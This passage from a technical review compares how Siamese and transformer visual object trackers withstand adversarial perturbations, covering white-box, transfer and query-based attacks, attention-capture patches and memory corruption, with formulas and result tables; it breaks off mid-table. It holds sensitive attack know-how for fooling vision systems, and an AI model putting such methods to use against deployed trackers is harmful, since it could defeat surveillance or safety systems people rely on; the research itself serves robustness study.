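The older attacks could be adapted to at least some transformer trackers, although their released code could not run on them. ROMTrack outputs scores and boxes at 256 positions, and the *Sensors* study had reported RTAA results for MixFormer. Chen and colleagues, who developed the LRR defence, had also run RTAA on ToMP-50, another transformer tracker, whose precision on OTB100 was 61.8 under attack and 90.0 with the defence on. More recently, Liang and colleagues retrained several older attacks for AVTrack. RTAA lowered its success score on DTB70 from 65.0 to 12.4,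 close to the 8.2 under their own attack. These cases weaken the first premise, that the older attacks could not run, but strengthen the conclusion, since researchers could have tested such trackers with gradients by adapting existing methods.

The ABBG results directly support separating black-box from white-box results. On the same GOT-10k videos and from the same clean score, MixFormer lost 10.2% of its AO under the black-box IoU attack and 99.7% under the white-box ABBG attack. Earlier results for SiamRPN showed a similar gap between the IoU attack and RTAA, another white-box attack.

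A differentiable output lets an attacker compute a gradient, but following that gradient may not defeat the tracker. RTS kept almost two thirds of its success score on UAV123 under TrackPGD, even though its mask is differentiable. The argument about differentiable outputs therefore shows only that the robustness of MixFormer and ROMTrack was unproven. The ABBG experiment later showed that both trackers were fragile.

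Several years earlier, research on image classifiers had similarly shown that standard attacks can fail on a vulnerable model because they cannot find a useful direction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences against white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unhelpful to an attacker. The researchers replaced the steps that caused this with smooth approximations, or averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially.

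Unlike those defences, the trackers had mostly intact gradients, and the older attacks lacked a loss that fitted the trackers' outputs. MixFormer's box coordinates are differentiable with respect to the input pixels, so ABBG needed no workaround. ROMTrack's choice of the highest-scoring position and AVTrack's gates are closer to the classifier defences, because each contains a step that blocks the gradient. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the raw scores from before that step.

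Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons. One is that a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack. This happened with OSTrackSTS, whose VOT robustness fell by 30.9% under the black-box IoU attack and by 0.8% under the white-box TrackPGD. A blocked gradient was probably not the cause, since TrackPGD had not perturbed the tracking network's input. Another sign is that an attack does not grow stronger with a larger budget. This happened when SPARK attacked TransT on UAV123, though the fixed step size is a simpler explanation there. When an attack has little effect, the attack should therefore be checked before drawing conclusions about the tracker.

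TransT-M, MixFormer and ROMTrack all failed so completely under ABBG that the differences in their scores are little evidence of which is the most robust. TransT-M kept the highest AO, at 0.027, although MixFormer and ROMTrack mix template and search features more thoroughly. This is the reverse of the order predicted by the claim about cross-attention. Running ABBG at smaller budgets, where the trackers still follow the target for part of each video, would give a more useful comparison.

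The black-box results are still relevant when an attacker can only query MixFormer and has neither its weights nor a similar model, because that attacker cannot run ABBG. The IoU attack caused a 10.2% loss in this setting, although a better query-based attack could do more damage.

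## Perturbations transferred from other models

The noise in a transfer attack can come from networks that are not trackers. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking*, computed it using gradients from eight convolutional networks that classify photographs. They tested this attack, AMGA (adaptive meta-gradient adversarial attack), on SiamCAR, SiamRPN++, DiMP and four transformer trackers: TransT, MixFormer, OSTrack and SeqTrack. SeqTrack outputs the coordinates of its box one at a time, each depending on those before it.

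Unlike RTAA, AMGA does not use the victim's own loss, so a weak loss cannot make a tracker look robust.

### Eight classifiers, momentum and smoothing

The eight networks are InceptionV3, ResNet-152, MobileNetV2, DenseNet-161, VGG-19, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and Wide ResNet-50. In each round, AMGA draws n + 1 of them at random, uses the first n together and holds the last one back. For an image x, classifier i outputs pᵢ(x), a list of probabilities for the classes it knows. The attack combines these lists into a weighted average:

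p(x) = Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x), with Σ βᵢ = 1

The attack learns the weights βᵢ while it optimizes the noise. It seeks noise that maximizes the cross-entropy loss between p(x) and the correct class. Suppose two equally weighted classifiers assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class. The average is 0.6 and the loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Even if the noise reduces the first probability to zero, the average is still 0.15 and the loss is 1.90. To raise the loss further, the noise must also lower the second probability.

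A tracking video has no class label, and Tian and colleagues do not explain where the correct class comes from. The classifiers' predictions on the clean image are one possible source.

Because the classifiers change from round to round, their gradients can point in opposite directions. AMGA therefore keeps a running sum of past gradients, called momentum:

mₖ₊₁ = μ mₖ + g / ‖g‖

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + α · sign(mₖ₊₁)

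Here g is the new gradient, δ is the noise, α is the step size and μ is 0.9. If m is 0.5 at some pixel and the new normalised gradient there is −0.2, the sum is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, which is still positive, so the pixel's value keeps changing in the same direction.

After several such steps, which Tian and colleagues call meta-training, the held-out classifier adds one more signed step, called meta-testing. This is meant to produce noise that works on networks the attack has not used. In the equations as written, though, the added step does not correct the earlier ones. Tian and colleagues did not test the ensemble without the held-out step, so their results do not show whether meta-testing improves on an ordinary ensemble.

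AMGA also randomly rescales and pads the image before each step. Finally, it blurs the noise using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation σ of one pixel. The blur removes most of the fine patterns and keeps coarse ones. For example, stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next keep about 1% of their strength, while a wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 93%.

On OTB100, which Tian and colleagues call OTB2015, the full attack lowered SiamRPN++'s success score by 0.219. The drop was about 0.145 without momentum and 0.154 without smoothing.

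### Which frames AMGA perturbs, and by how much

The paper is unclear about which frames carry the noise. The researchers write that they used the adversarial examples on the initial frame, which, taken literally, means that they attacked only the template and left every search region clean. But they also blame the weaker results of heavy smoothing on differences in the noise between consecutive frames, which suggests that later frames carried noise too. AMGA's reported speed of 1.1 frames a second also suggests this, because a single calculation on the first frame would hardly slow down a video of several hundred frames.

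A third possibility is that they computed noise on the first frame and added it to all later ones, since their conclusion mentions noise that transfers to subsequent frames. Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, made such an attack work by training a generator to compute one noise pattern from the template and adding that pattern to every search region. With ε = 8, the attack lowered SiamRPN++'s success score on OTB100 from 0.69 to 0.149.

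The comparison between trackers depends on which frames carry the noise. If only the template does, MixFormer can get some clean information from its online templates and DiMP from its stored frames, while SiamRPN++ and TransT have only the corrupted template. If every frame carries noise, the online templates and stored frames are corrupted too.

Tian and colleagues do not state a budget ε or the number of steps. They give a step size of 0.01, which would be 2.55 brightness levels if they scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, and add that the attack adjusts it during optimisation. The best evidence of the noise's strength is its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which was 31.76 decibels:

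PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

Solving for r, the root-mean-square change to a pixel, gives about 6.6 levels. This average is plausible for an attack with ε = 10, but individual pixels may have changed by more than 10 levels.

The strength of the noise also changed when Tian and colleagues varied the smoothing. By the same formula, r was 12.4 levels at σ = 0.5, 6.6 at σ = 1 and 10.4 at σ = 2. More blur should make the same noise fainter, so the attack must have produced stronger noise before the blur at σ = 2 than at σ = 1. The damage to SiamRPN++ fell steadily as σ rose, but because the noise strength also changed, this does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

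### Different orders on different datasets

The table shows success scores for OTB100 and LaSOT and AO for GOT-10k, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Tracker | OTB100 | LaSOT | GOT-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 0.673 → 0.533 (20.8%) | 0.457 → 0.224 (51.0%) | 0.568 → 0.419 (26.2%) |
| SiamRPN++ | 0.639 → 0.420 (34.3%) | 0.495 → 0.283 (42.8%) | 0.512 → 0.403 (21.3%) |
| DiMP | 0.664 → 0.363 (45.3%) | 0.569 → 0.371 (34.8%) | 0.606 → 0.424 (30.0%) |
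| TransT | 0.678 → 0.464 (31.6%) | 0.642 → 0.458 (28.7%) | 0.723 → 0.586 (18.9%) |
| MixFormer | 0.690 → 0.388 (43.8%) | 0.702 → 0.443 (36.9%) | 0.720 → 0.548 (23.9%) |
| OSTrack | 0.676 → 0.374 (44.7%) | 0.691 → 0.492 (28.8%) | 0.708 → 0.491 (30.6%) |
| SeqTrack | 0.687 → 0.386 (43.8%) | 0.698 → 0.430 (38.4%) | 0.745 → 0.512 (31.3%) |

Which family appeared more fragile depended on the benchmark. On OTB100, the four transformers lost 41% of their score on average and the two Siamese trackers lost 28%. On LaSOT, the average losses were 33% for the transformers and 47% for the Siamese trackers. On GOT-10k, they were close, at 26% for the transformers and 24% for the Siamese trackers.

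SiamCAR's rank changed the most, from the smallest loss of the seven trackers on OTB100 to the largest on LaSOT. The rank correlation between the losses on the two datasets is about −0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse. With only seven trackers, this is compatible with no relationship.

The versions of the Siamese trackers may explain part of the reversal. SiamRPN++ has a clean success score of 0.639 on OTB100 here, compared with about 0.695 in other studies, and SiamCAR has 0.457 on LaSOT, compared with 0.516 in the tests by Jia and colleagues. Tian and colleagues used the publicly released weights without further training, but some trackers have several releases.

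The videos probably matter too. In *Attack Intensity is Target-Related*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed a sparse attack that changes only a small set of key pixels in the first frame. They found that the amount of noise needed to mislead a tracker depends strongly on the target's appearance, including its visual complexity and number of distinct regions. If such features affect some trackers more than others, the trackers could rank differently on a dataset with different targets.

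AMGA did more damage to transformers on OTB100 than the black-box attacks in the *Sensors* study did. MixFormer lost about twice as much of its success score under AMGA as under the IoU attack, and TransT lost more than three times as much. But on GOT-10k, TransT lost less under AMGA than under the IoU attack. These comparisons are rough because the attacks may have added different amounts of noise.

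Tian and colleagues also compare AMGA with older attacks on SiamRPN++, and report success drops of 0.219 for AMGA, 0.196 for the IoU attack and 0.372 for CSA. The last two figures match published results that start from clean scores of 0.695 and 0.696, while their own clean score is 0.639. They probably copied these drops instead of rerunning the attacks, so the three attacks were not compared under equal conditions.

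### Damage beyond random noise

Tian and colleagues also ran each tracker with Gaussian noise of the same magnitude. The next table divides each loss into two parts, first the loss under Gaussian noise and then the further loss under AMGA, both as percentages of the clean score.

| Tracker | OTB100 | LaSOT | GOT-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 4.2 + 16.6 | 6.3 + 44.6 | 7.9 + 18.3 |
| SiamRPN++ | 2.0 + 32.2 | 0.2 + 42.6 | 6.1 + 15.2 |
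| DiMP | 2.4 + 42.9 | 9.8 + 25.0 | 15.5 + 14.5 |
| TransT | 4.4 + 27.1 | 0.2 + 28.5 | 13.8 + 5.1 |
| MixFormer | 7.4 + 36.4 | 2.8 + 34.0 | 5.3 + 18.6 |
| OSTrack | 12.4 + 32.2 | 1.9 + 26.9 | 8.9 + 21.8 |
| SeqTrack | 9.3 + 34.5 | 5.7 + 32.7 | 9.7 + 21.6 |

On OTB100, OSTrack lost about ten percentage points more than SiamRPN++, but random noise accounted for the whole gap. The further loss under AMGA was 32.2% for both. On GOT-10k, random noise caused almost three quarters of TransT's loss and just over half of DiMP's. The further loss there averaged 16.8% for both the Siamese trackers and the transformers. Subtracting the loss from random noise therefore removes the small difference between the families on GOT-10k and narrows the one on OTB100. On LaSOT, the Siamese trackers still lost more.

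The control is imperfect because AMGA blurs its noise, while Tian and colleagues do not mention blurring the random noise. Two patterns of equal magnitude can affect a tracker differently if one is coarse and the other fine. Random noise with the same blur would give a better estimate of how much of the effect is adversarial.

Measured sensitivity to random noise also differs between laboratories. TransT lost only 0.2% of its LaSOT score here but 14.4% in tests by Jia and colleagues, so one measurement is not enough to show that a tracker is generally sensitive to noise.

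### Low-frequency noise found by querying

*Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* (Hou, Bao and colleagues, 2025) also uses coarse noise, in a query-based attack. The method uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, and searches only among the slowly varying ones, which leaves far fewer patterns to try. A 256-by-256-pixel crop has 65,536 such waves in each colour channel. Keeping only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, for example, would leave 1,024.

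The four victims were SiamRPN++, DiMP and two transformer trackers, TrTr and GRM. The table gives success scores and relative drops.

| Tracker | OTB100 | UAV123 | LaSOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 → 0.163 (76.5%) | 0.605 → 0.165 (72.7%) | 0.495 → 0.208 (58.0%) |
| DiMP | 0.671 → 0.257 (61.7%) | – | – |
| TrTr | 0.683 → 0.160 (76.6%) | – | – |
| GRM | 0.701 → 0.165 (76.5%) | 0.701 → 0.184 (73.8%) | 0.699 → 0.194 (72.2%) |

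SiamRPN++ and the two transformers lost almost exactly the same share of their scores on OTB100, and the noise was about equally visible on all three, with SSIM between 85% and 87%. On LaSOT, GRM lost more than SiamRPN++ and ended with a slightly lower score. The transformers also did worse on VOT2018, where TrTr failed 1,428 times and GRM 1,607 times under attack, compared with 1,247 for SiamRPN++ and 941 for DiMP.

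These losses are much larger than those under AMGA, but the noise was more visible and the search could adapt it to each tracker. The attack took 128 to 156 milliseconds per frame. A faster version that used noise patterns prepared in advance took 51 to 62 milliseconds and did less damage, leaving EAO scores of 0.071 to 0.085 instead of 0.009 to 0.024.

### CSA and the relatives of SiamRPN++

CSA's noise, learned from SiamRPN++, did little damage to most of the transformers in earlier tests, and it does not transfer to every Siamese tracker either. Nakka and Salzmann tested it on SiamMask (which also predicts a mask), a version of SiamRPN++ with the smaller MobileNet backbone, and SiamFC. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

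| Victim | Backbone | Region proposal network | Test | Relative drop under CSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (source) | ResNet-50 | yes | OTB100, success | 52.0% |
| SiamMask | ResNet-50 | yes | OTB100, success | 68.8% |
| SiamRPN++ | MobileNet | yes | OTB100, success | 59.6% |
| SiamFC | AlexNet | no | OTB100, success | −1.1% |
| TransT | ResNet-50 | no | OTB100, success | 4.2% |
| MixFormer | CvT | no | OTB100, success | 8.0% |
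| SiamRPN | AlexNet-like | yes | GOT-10k, AO | 5.9% |
| DaSiamRPN | AlexNet-like | yes | GOT-10k, AO | 19.3% |

SiamMask and the MobileNet tracker lost even more than SiamRPN++, while SiamFC was unaffected. Nakka and Salzmann suggest that SiamFC escaped because it has a different backbone and no region proposal network. The other rows suggest that sharing only one of these features with SiamRPN++ does not make a tracker very vulnerable. Both SiamRPN, which has a proposal network but a shallow backbone, and TransT, which has a ResNet-50 backbone but no proposal network, lost little. The MobileNet result shows that the backbone need not be identical, but MobileNet and ResNet-50 are both deep networks, and the two versions of SiamRPN++ probably had similar training.

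Nakka and Salzmann's own, stronger generator did not overcome this limit. It uses CSA's losses plus one that raises the score of a false box away from the centre. It reduced success scores by 75.3% for SiamMask and 66.7% for the MobileNet tracker, but by only 1.8% for SiamFC. The added loss mainly increased the damage to trackers that CSA already worked against.

CSA's attack proxy is one likely reason it generalises poorly. CSA shrinks the widths and heights that SiamRPN++ predicts relative to its anchors. TransT has no anchors, so a pattern that shrinks a box in SiamRPN++ need not do so in TransT. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues also attribute CSA's poor generalisation to its dependence on the Siamese architecture and loss. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Pluggable Attack for Visual Object Tracking* that attacks on a tracker's final decisions are specific to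 that tracker's design.

An attack on a tracker's internal features may depend less on the form of its output. *Saliency-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Visual Trackers* (2026) uses text descriptions to find regions that resemble the target, then alters the search-region features so that the tracker separates the target from the background less confidently.

Crop size may also affect how well CSA transfers. Yan and colleagues enlarge each search region from 255 to 512 pixels, pass it through the generator and shrink the result back. The generator therefore learned to perturb objects at the scale of SiamRPN++'s crops, and another tracker may crop the frame more tightly or more loosely. None of the transfer tests separates the effect of crop size from that of differences between the networks.

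### From convolutional networks to transformers

AMGA's results show that perturbations can transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. Its noise comes entirely from convolutional classifiers, but the three trackers with transformer backbones (MixFormer, OSTrack and SeqTrack) lost 44% on average on OTB100, compared with 33% for the four with convolutional backbones. The trackers with transformer backbones also lost more on GOT-10k (29% compared with 24%), but less on LaSOT (35% compared with 39%).

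A closer match between the classifiers and the tracker's backbone did not make the attack stronger either. TransT's ResNet-50 is closely related to two of the eight classifiers, but TransT's performance dropped the least on GOT-10k and, by a negligible margin, on LaSOT. On OTB100, only SiamCAR's performance dropped less.

Noise computed on a tracker transfers less evenly. When Jia and colleagues applied RTAA noise from SiamRPN++ to other trackers, SiamCAR lost far more of its OTB100 score than TransT, a transformer. Small losses were not limited to transformers, since DiMP and RT-MDNet, which are both convolutional, lost only 22% and 20%. The CSA results have a similar pattern, with large losses for trackers closely related to SiamRPN++ and small ones for most others, whether or not they use attention.

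AMGA, CSA, Nakka and Salzmann's attack, and RTAA as used in this transfer test all took their gradients from convolutional networks. A direct test of transfer between transformer trackers would be to compute noise on OSTrack, for example, and apply it to both ROMTrack and SiamRPN++. If ROMTrack's performance dropped much more than SiamRPN++'s, an attacker with one freely available transformer tracker could threaten others without access to their weights.

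## Whether attention makes a tracker more or less robust

Transformer trackers lost more performance than Siamese trackers in some tests and less in others, so tests of complete trackers have not shown how attention affects robustness. Its mechanism suggests it could help or hurt. Attention gives a tracker context from the whole search region and repeatedly compares that region with the template, which could dilute the effect of noise. But the softmax can let one altered token draw most of the attention, and noise may spread to the template or persist in memory. Most of these arguments are still conjecture for trackers that follow one object with a box. The more direct measurements come from image classifiers, object detectors and other kinds of tracker.

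### Linear comparison and non-linear features

Chen and colleagues call correlation a "local linear matching process" and see this as a limit on its accuracy. Being local and linear also limits how noise affects the comparison. Since correlation is linear for a fixed template, doubling a change in the search features only doubles the change in the response. It is also local, so a change in one feature affects only the positions where the template covers that feature. SiamRPN++ slides a 7 × 7 template over a 31 × 31 map, so a change in one feature affects at most 49 of the 625 positions.

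A linear comparison can still give the wrong answer. Sliding the template [1, 2] along the search signal [0, 1, 2, 0] gives responses of 2, 5 and 2. If noise raises the last search feature from 0 to 2, the responses become 2, 5 and 6, and the peak moves from the second position to the third.

SiamRPN++'s near-zero scores under RTAA show that linear correlation did not protect it. The features it correlates come from a deep convolutional network, which is not linear and can turn faint noise into a large change. Each filter in the first layer of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. As an illustration, suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Randomly raising or lowering each input value by 10 brightness levels typically moves the filter's output by about 12, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight moves the output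 by 147, and later layers can amplify the difference.

### How one token can capture attention

In attention, a change in one score affects the weights of all the others. Suppose a query has equal scaled scores with four keys, so each key has a weight of 0.25. If noise raises one score by 3, the weight of that key becomes

e³ / (e³ + 1 + 1 + 1) = 20.1 / 23.1 = 0.87

The other three keys share the remaining 0.13, and the output is mostly the value of the altered token.

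It is harder for one token to capture most of the attention when there are more tokens. OSTrack starts with 320. If all their scores were equal, raising one by 3 would give it a weight of only 0.06, and a weight of 0.87 would require raising it by about 7.7. Softmax can also limit the effect of noise when one clean token scores well above the rest. If one of four scores is 6 and the others are 0, the highest-scoring token has a weight of 0.99. Raising another score by 3 only lowers that weight to 0.95.

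Robustness also depends on which image patch supplies the keys. When cross-attention carries information from the template to the search region, the keys and values come from the template. Noise in the search region then changes the queries, but an altered search token cannot draw a large share of the attention weight to itself. An altered token can do this in self-attention within the search region and in the joint attention of MixFormer and OSTrack, because search tokens also supply keys there.

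Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, tested this weakness with adversarial patches, which are small squares whose pixels the attacker can set to any value. They first showed why ordinary gradient attacks may miss it. The gradient of an attention layer has two parts:

gradient = [(∇A) X + A · 1] W_V

X holds the tokens, A holds the attention weights, W_V is the matrix that produces the values, and 1 is a matrix of ones. The first part describes how a change affects the attention weights, and the second describes how it affects the values. In vision transformers, the first part was typically about 20 times smaller than the second on a sample image. An ordinary attack therefore mostly changes the values and treats the attention weights as nearly constant.

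To attack the weights directly, Lovisotto and colleagues raised the scores before the softmax:

L = (1/n) Σ B(j, i\*), over all n queries j

B(j, i\*) is the score between query j and the key of the token under the patch. They combined this loss over all heads and layers, favouring the most vulnerable ones, and added it to the usual classification loss.

The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels and covered exactly one token in the top-left corner. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly. ViT-B and DeiT-B are vision transformers of the same size, trained differently. The last column shows results for the stronger of two versions of the attention loss.

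| Network | No patch | Patch, ordinary loss | Patch, attention loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0 | 41.7 | 39.8 |

The transformers did worse than ResNet-50, but the ordinary loss caused most of the damage, so the gap is only weak evidence that captured attention was the cause. The ranking also depended on the strength of the attack. Without momentum, the 384-pixel DeiT-B kept 58.8% and ResNet-50 kept 55.1%, but with momentum, ResNet-50 did better. Lovisotto and colleagues also caution that a patch in the centre of the image could harm a convolutional network more.

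Their tests on DETR, a detector that passes features from a ResNet to a transformer, give clearer evidence about attention. They placed a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image away from most of the objects, and ignored detections that mostly overlapped it. With ResNet-101, mean average precision fell from 54.4 to 31.8 when the attack used the ordinary loss, and to 2.1 when it used only the attention loss in the transformer's first layer, so misdirecting attention was enough to hide most objects. DETR was less vulnerable with ResNet-50, where precision fell from 53.0 to 29.5 under the attention loss alone and to 21.0 under both losses.

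These patches change one token without any limit on its pixels, whereas most attacks on trackers use faint noise, which at ε = 10 changes every token slightly. In a simulation, Lovisotto and colleagues found that one key needs a smaller change to capture attention when the projection weights are large, the tokens have many dimensions and their average is far from zero. Trained vision transformers often meet these conditions, so the weakness is plausible in trackers too. Showing that it matters there would require attacking the attention scores of a tracker such as OSTrack within the usual noise limit.

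### Classifiers and detectors

Lovisotto and colleagues compared ready-made networks, which differ in size and training as well as in attention. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared two more closely matched networks, DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, with about 25 million. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, and the two reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%.

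Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the transformer DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 kept 17.8% when pixels could change by about a quarter of a brightness level. At 4 levels, both fell to zero. Attacks on trackers usually allow about 10 levels, so the transformer's small advantage disappeared at changes well below that limit.

Bai and colleagues then used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. ResNet-50 reached 26.4% under AutoAttack with ReLU, its usual activation function (the non-linear operation between layers). Replacing ReLU with GELU, the smoother function that DeiT-S uses, raised the result to 35.51%, nearly identical to DeiT-S's 35.50%. The activation function therefore accounted for a gap that might otherwise have been attributed to attention.

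Training also explained a difference under patches. With four patches of optimised texture covering up to 10% of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained on heavily altered images, including ones made by pasting part of one photograph into another. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when it was trained with two of the same kinds of alteration.

The two networks used different optimisers because the one that suits DeiT-S made adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapse. When DeiT-S was trained with the ResNet recipe instead, its accuracy under PGD, a standard gradient attack, fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, close to the ReLU ResNet's 32.3%. The experiment shows that the two designs can be about equally robust with suitable training, but it does not isolate the effect of attention.

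More recent work has not settled the question. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformer failures, likewise reports that early claims of robustness often rested on comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. It also reports that transformers' performance falls more steeply when an attack shifts the phase of the waves that make up an image. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that studies comparing the two designs are largely empirical and do not analyse the role of attention in adversarial training.

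Detection is closer to tracking than classification is, because the network must output a position as well as a class. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked four versions of DETR using PGD with a budget of 10 levels. On COCO, the ResNet-50 version's average precision fell from 0.420 to 0.095, and all four versions lost between 77% and 80% of their average precision. The attack used only class labels, so its noise did not directly target the boxes.

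Nazeri and colleagues conclude that DETR is vulnerable in a similar way to convolutional detectors, but they did not run a white-box attack on a convolutional detector. They only transferred noise from DETR to one, Faster R-CNN. Noise from the ResNet-50 version of DETR lowered Faster R-CNN's precision by about 0.178, which is 54.8% of the 0.325 that DETR itself lost. By the same measure, PGD noise transferred between versions of DETR at rates of 94% to 109%.

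The gap narrowed on KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, where PGD noise from DETR transferred to Faster R-CNN at 78% to 86%. Faster R-CNN had a much higher clean score, 0.553 compared with 0.378 for the ResNet-50 DETR, so it had more precision to lose. Every DETR in the study also has a convolutional backbone. Attention did not make these detectors safe, but the results don't show whether it made them more vulnerable.

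### Context, repeated comparison and hidden outputs

Global context could help a tracker if clean parts of the search region outweighed a corrupted part. This argument applies better to occlusion and other local disturbances than to an attack that alters every pixel, because attention then spreads noise along with context.

Image classifiers can also handle naturally difficult images better without being more robust to attacks. DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9.0 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Bai and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the transformer architecture, but that architecture had no advantage under strong attacks. Better tracking through fog or occlusion is therefore weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

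Repeated comparison may also help defend a tracker, because if noise spoils the match between template and search region in one layer, a later layer can compare them again. *Mobile Vision Transformer-based Visual Object Tracking* (2023) compares two versions of a small tracker on clean video, one trained with the template and search features joined inside the backbone (early fusion) and one trained without this. Joining the features raised the main overlap scores by 1.9% on average over four datasets. It also lowered the failure rate by 3.7% on the NfS30 dataset and by 2.6% on LaSOT. The paper calls this greater robustness, but the test included no attack.

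Under attack, a tracker's repeated comparisons do not fail independently, because every attention block receives features from the same noisy image, and a gradient attack can adjust that image to disturb many blocks at once. If MixFormer's 21 attention blocks did fail independently, each half the time, all 21 would fail together only about once in two million frames. The near-zero scores of MixFormer and ROMTrack under ABBG show that repeated comparison does not stop a white-box attack. It might still raise the amount of noise the attacker needs, but ABBG ran at only one noise budget, so its results cannot show this.

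Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues suggest that newer transformers are also harder to attack because they predict a box directly and do not expose candidate labels. That difference comes from the prediction head, not from attention. TransT uses attention and still exposes scored candidates, and a correlation tracker could use MixFormer's corner head. Attention also adds internal quantities that an attacker can use, such as the attention scores in Lovisotto and colleagues' loss.

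### Altered templates and discarded tokens

In a one-stream tracker with two-way fusion, noise in the search region can change the template features. OSTrack joins 64 template tokens and 256 search tokens. If a template token attended equally to all 320, 80% of its attention weight would go to search tokens. About 88 search tokens remain after the last round of candidate elimination, which would lower the share to 58%. Trained attention weights are not equal, so these figures show only that the search region could substantially affect the template features.

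MixFormer's asymmetric attention blocks this path, and ROMTrack blocks it for one of its two template copies. Both trackers still failed under ABBG, so protecting the template is not enough against an attacker who has access to gradients. In the transfer tests by Tian and colleagues, OSTrack's performance dropped more than MixFormer's on GOT-10k and less on LaSOT. The two trackers also have different backbones and heads, so neither result isolates the effect of two-way fusion.

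Candidate elimination is another possible weakness. If noise pushed the target's tokens far enough down OSTrack's attention ranking, the tracker would discard them and pass zeros to the head in their place.

Liang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to distrust hard choices of this kind, based on drone trackers that skip whole layers. Take a layer that runs only when its gate score exceeds a threshold, and two inputs that lie a distance h on either side of that threshold. Their outputs differ by an amount D, the difference between running the layer and skipping it. The change in output for each unit of change in input is therefore

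D / 2h

With D = 1, this ratio is 5 when h is 0.1 and 500 when h is 0.001. It has no upper limit as h shrinks.

The cut-off in candidate elimination has the same kind of jump, but the formula doesn't show how close a real target's tokens come to the cut-off. A 64×64-pixel target covers about 16 tokens. An attacker would have to push most of them down the ranking, and those that start near the top would have to drop many places. SiamRPN++ also has a jump where it chooses the highest-scoring candidate, so such jumps are not specific to attention.

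Experiments by Liang and colleagues show that reversing gates can make an attack stronger, but they concern skipped layers rather than discarded tokens. A direct test for OSTrack would be to count how often an attack discards target tokens, then repeat the attack with candidate elimination switched off. If the tracker scored much higher with elimination off at the same measured noise, then discarded tokens would be a cause of failure.

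### Damage stored in memory

An attack can keep harming a tracker after the noise stops if the tracker updates its template or keeps a memory. The best measurements of this effect for transformers come from Gebremedhin and colleagues' tests of DistractAttack. They attacked SAM2 on a 100-frame window from each of 104 videos, adding noise either to every frame or only to the first. The table gives tracking quality, which was 0.836 without an attack.

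| Budget ε | Same noise on every frame | Noise on the first frame only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.562 | 0.076 |
| 8 | 0.420 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 0.390 | 0.046 |

Adding noise to only the first frame did more damage than adding it to every frame, even at the same perturbation budget. The two attacks differed mainly in how often the tracker returned an empty mask when the target was visible. In their standard settings (ε = 4 for the first frame and ε = 8 for the whole video), this happened on 65.7% of frames with a visible target under first-frame noise and 15.8% under noise on every frame. The tracker drifted to a wrong place about equally often, on 9.3% and 10.8% of these frames respectively.

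The first-frame result shows that damage can last without any further noise, but not that attention stores damage more readily than correlation would. A Siamese tracker also uses a first-frame template throughout the video, so a corrupted template can harm every later prediction. If that template is fixed, noise in frame 50 cannot corrupt it, but the same noise can corrupt DiMP's target model, which DiMP updates from later frames. DiMP's fusion step uses no attention, so the weakness comes from updating and storage rather than from attention alone.

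Gebremedhin and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by giving less weight to memories in which the tracker had low confidence. They recomputed the attack against this defence. The defence raised tracking quality from 0.420 to 0.476 under whole-video noise and from 0.076 to 0.101 under first-frame noise. Adversarially adapting part of the image encoder raised the scores slightly more, to 0.515 and 0.129, and using both defences raised them to 0.532 and 0.133. Changing how attention reads the memory thus recovered little of the loss, perhaps because the stored features were already wrong or the tracker was confident in a bad memory.

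The same noise also worked on four other trackers built on SAM2. For pairs of different trackers, tracking quality ranged from 0.076 to 0.192 with first-frame noise and from 0.447 to 0.642 with whole-video noise. All five trackers share one set of SAM2 weights, so transferring noise between them is much easier than transferring it between independently trained networks.

Multi-object trackers provide further evidence about memory. Many newer ones represent each person by a query, a vector that the tracker updates and passes to the next frame. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, designed an attack that shrinks each vector towards zero and makes it less similar to the one from the previous frame. The table shows the effect on MOT20, a dataset of dense crowds, with ε = 8. HOTA measures, from 0 to 100, how well a tracker detects people and keeps their identities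 correct.

| Tracker | What it carries forward | Clean HOTA | HOTA under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
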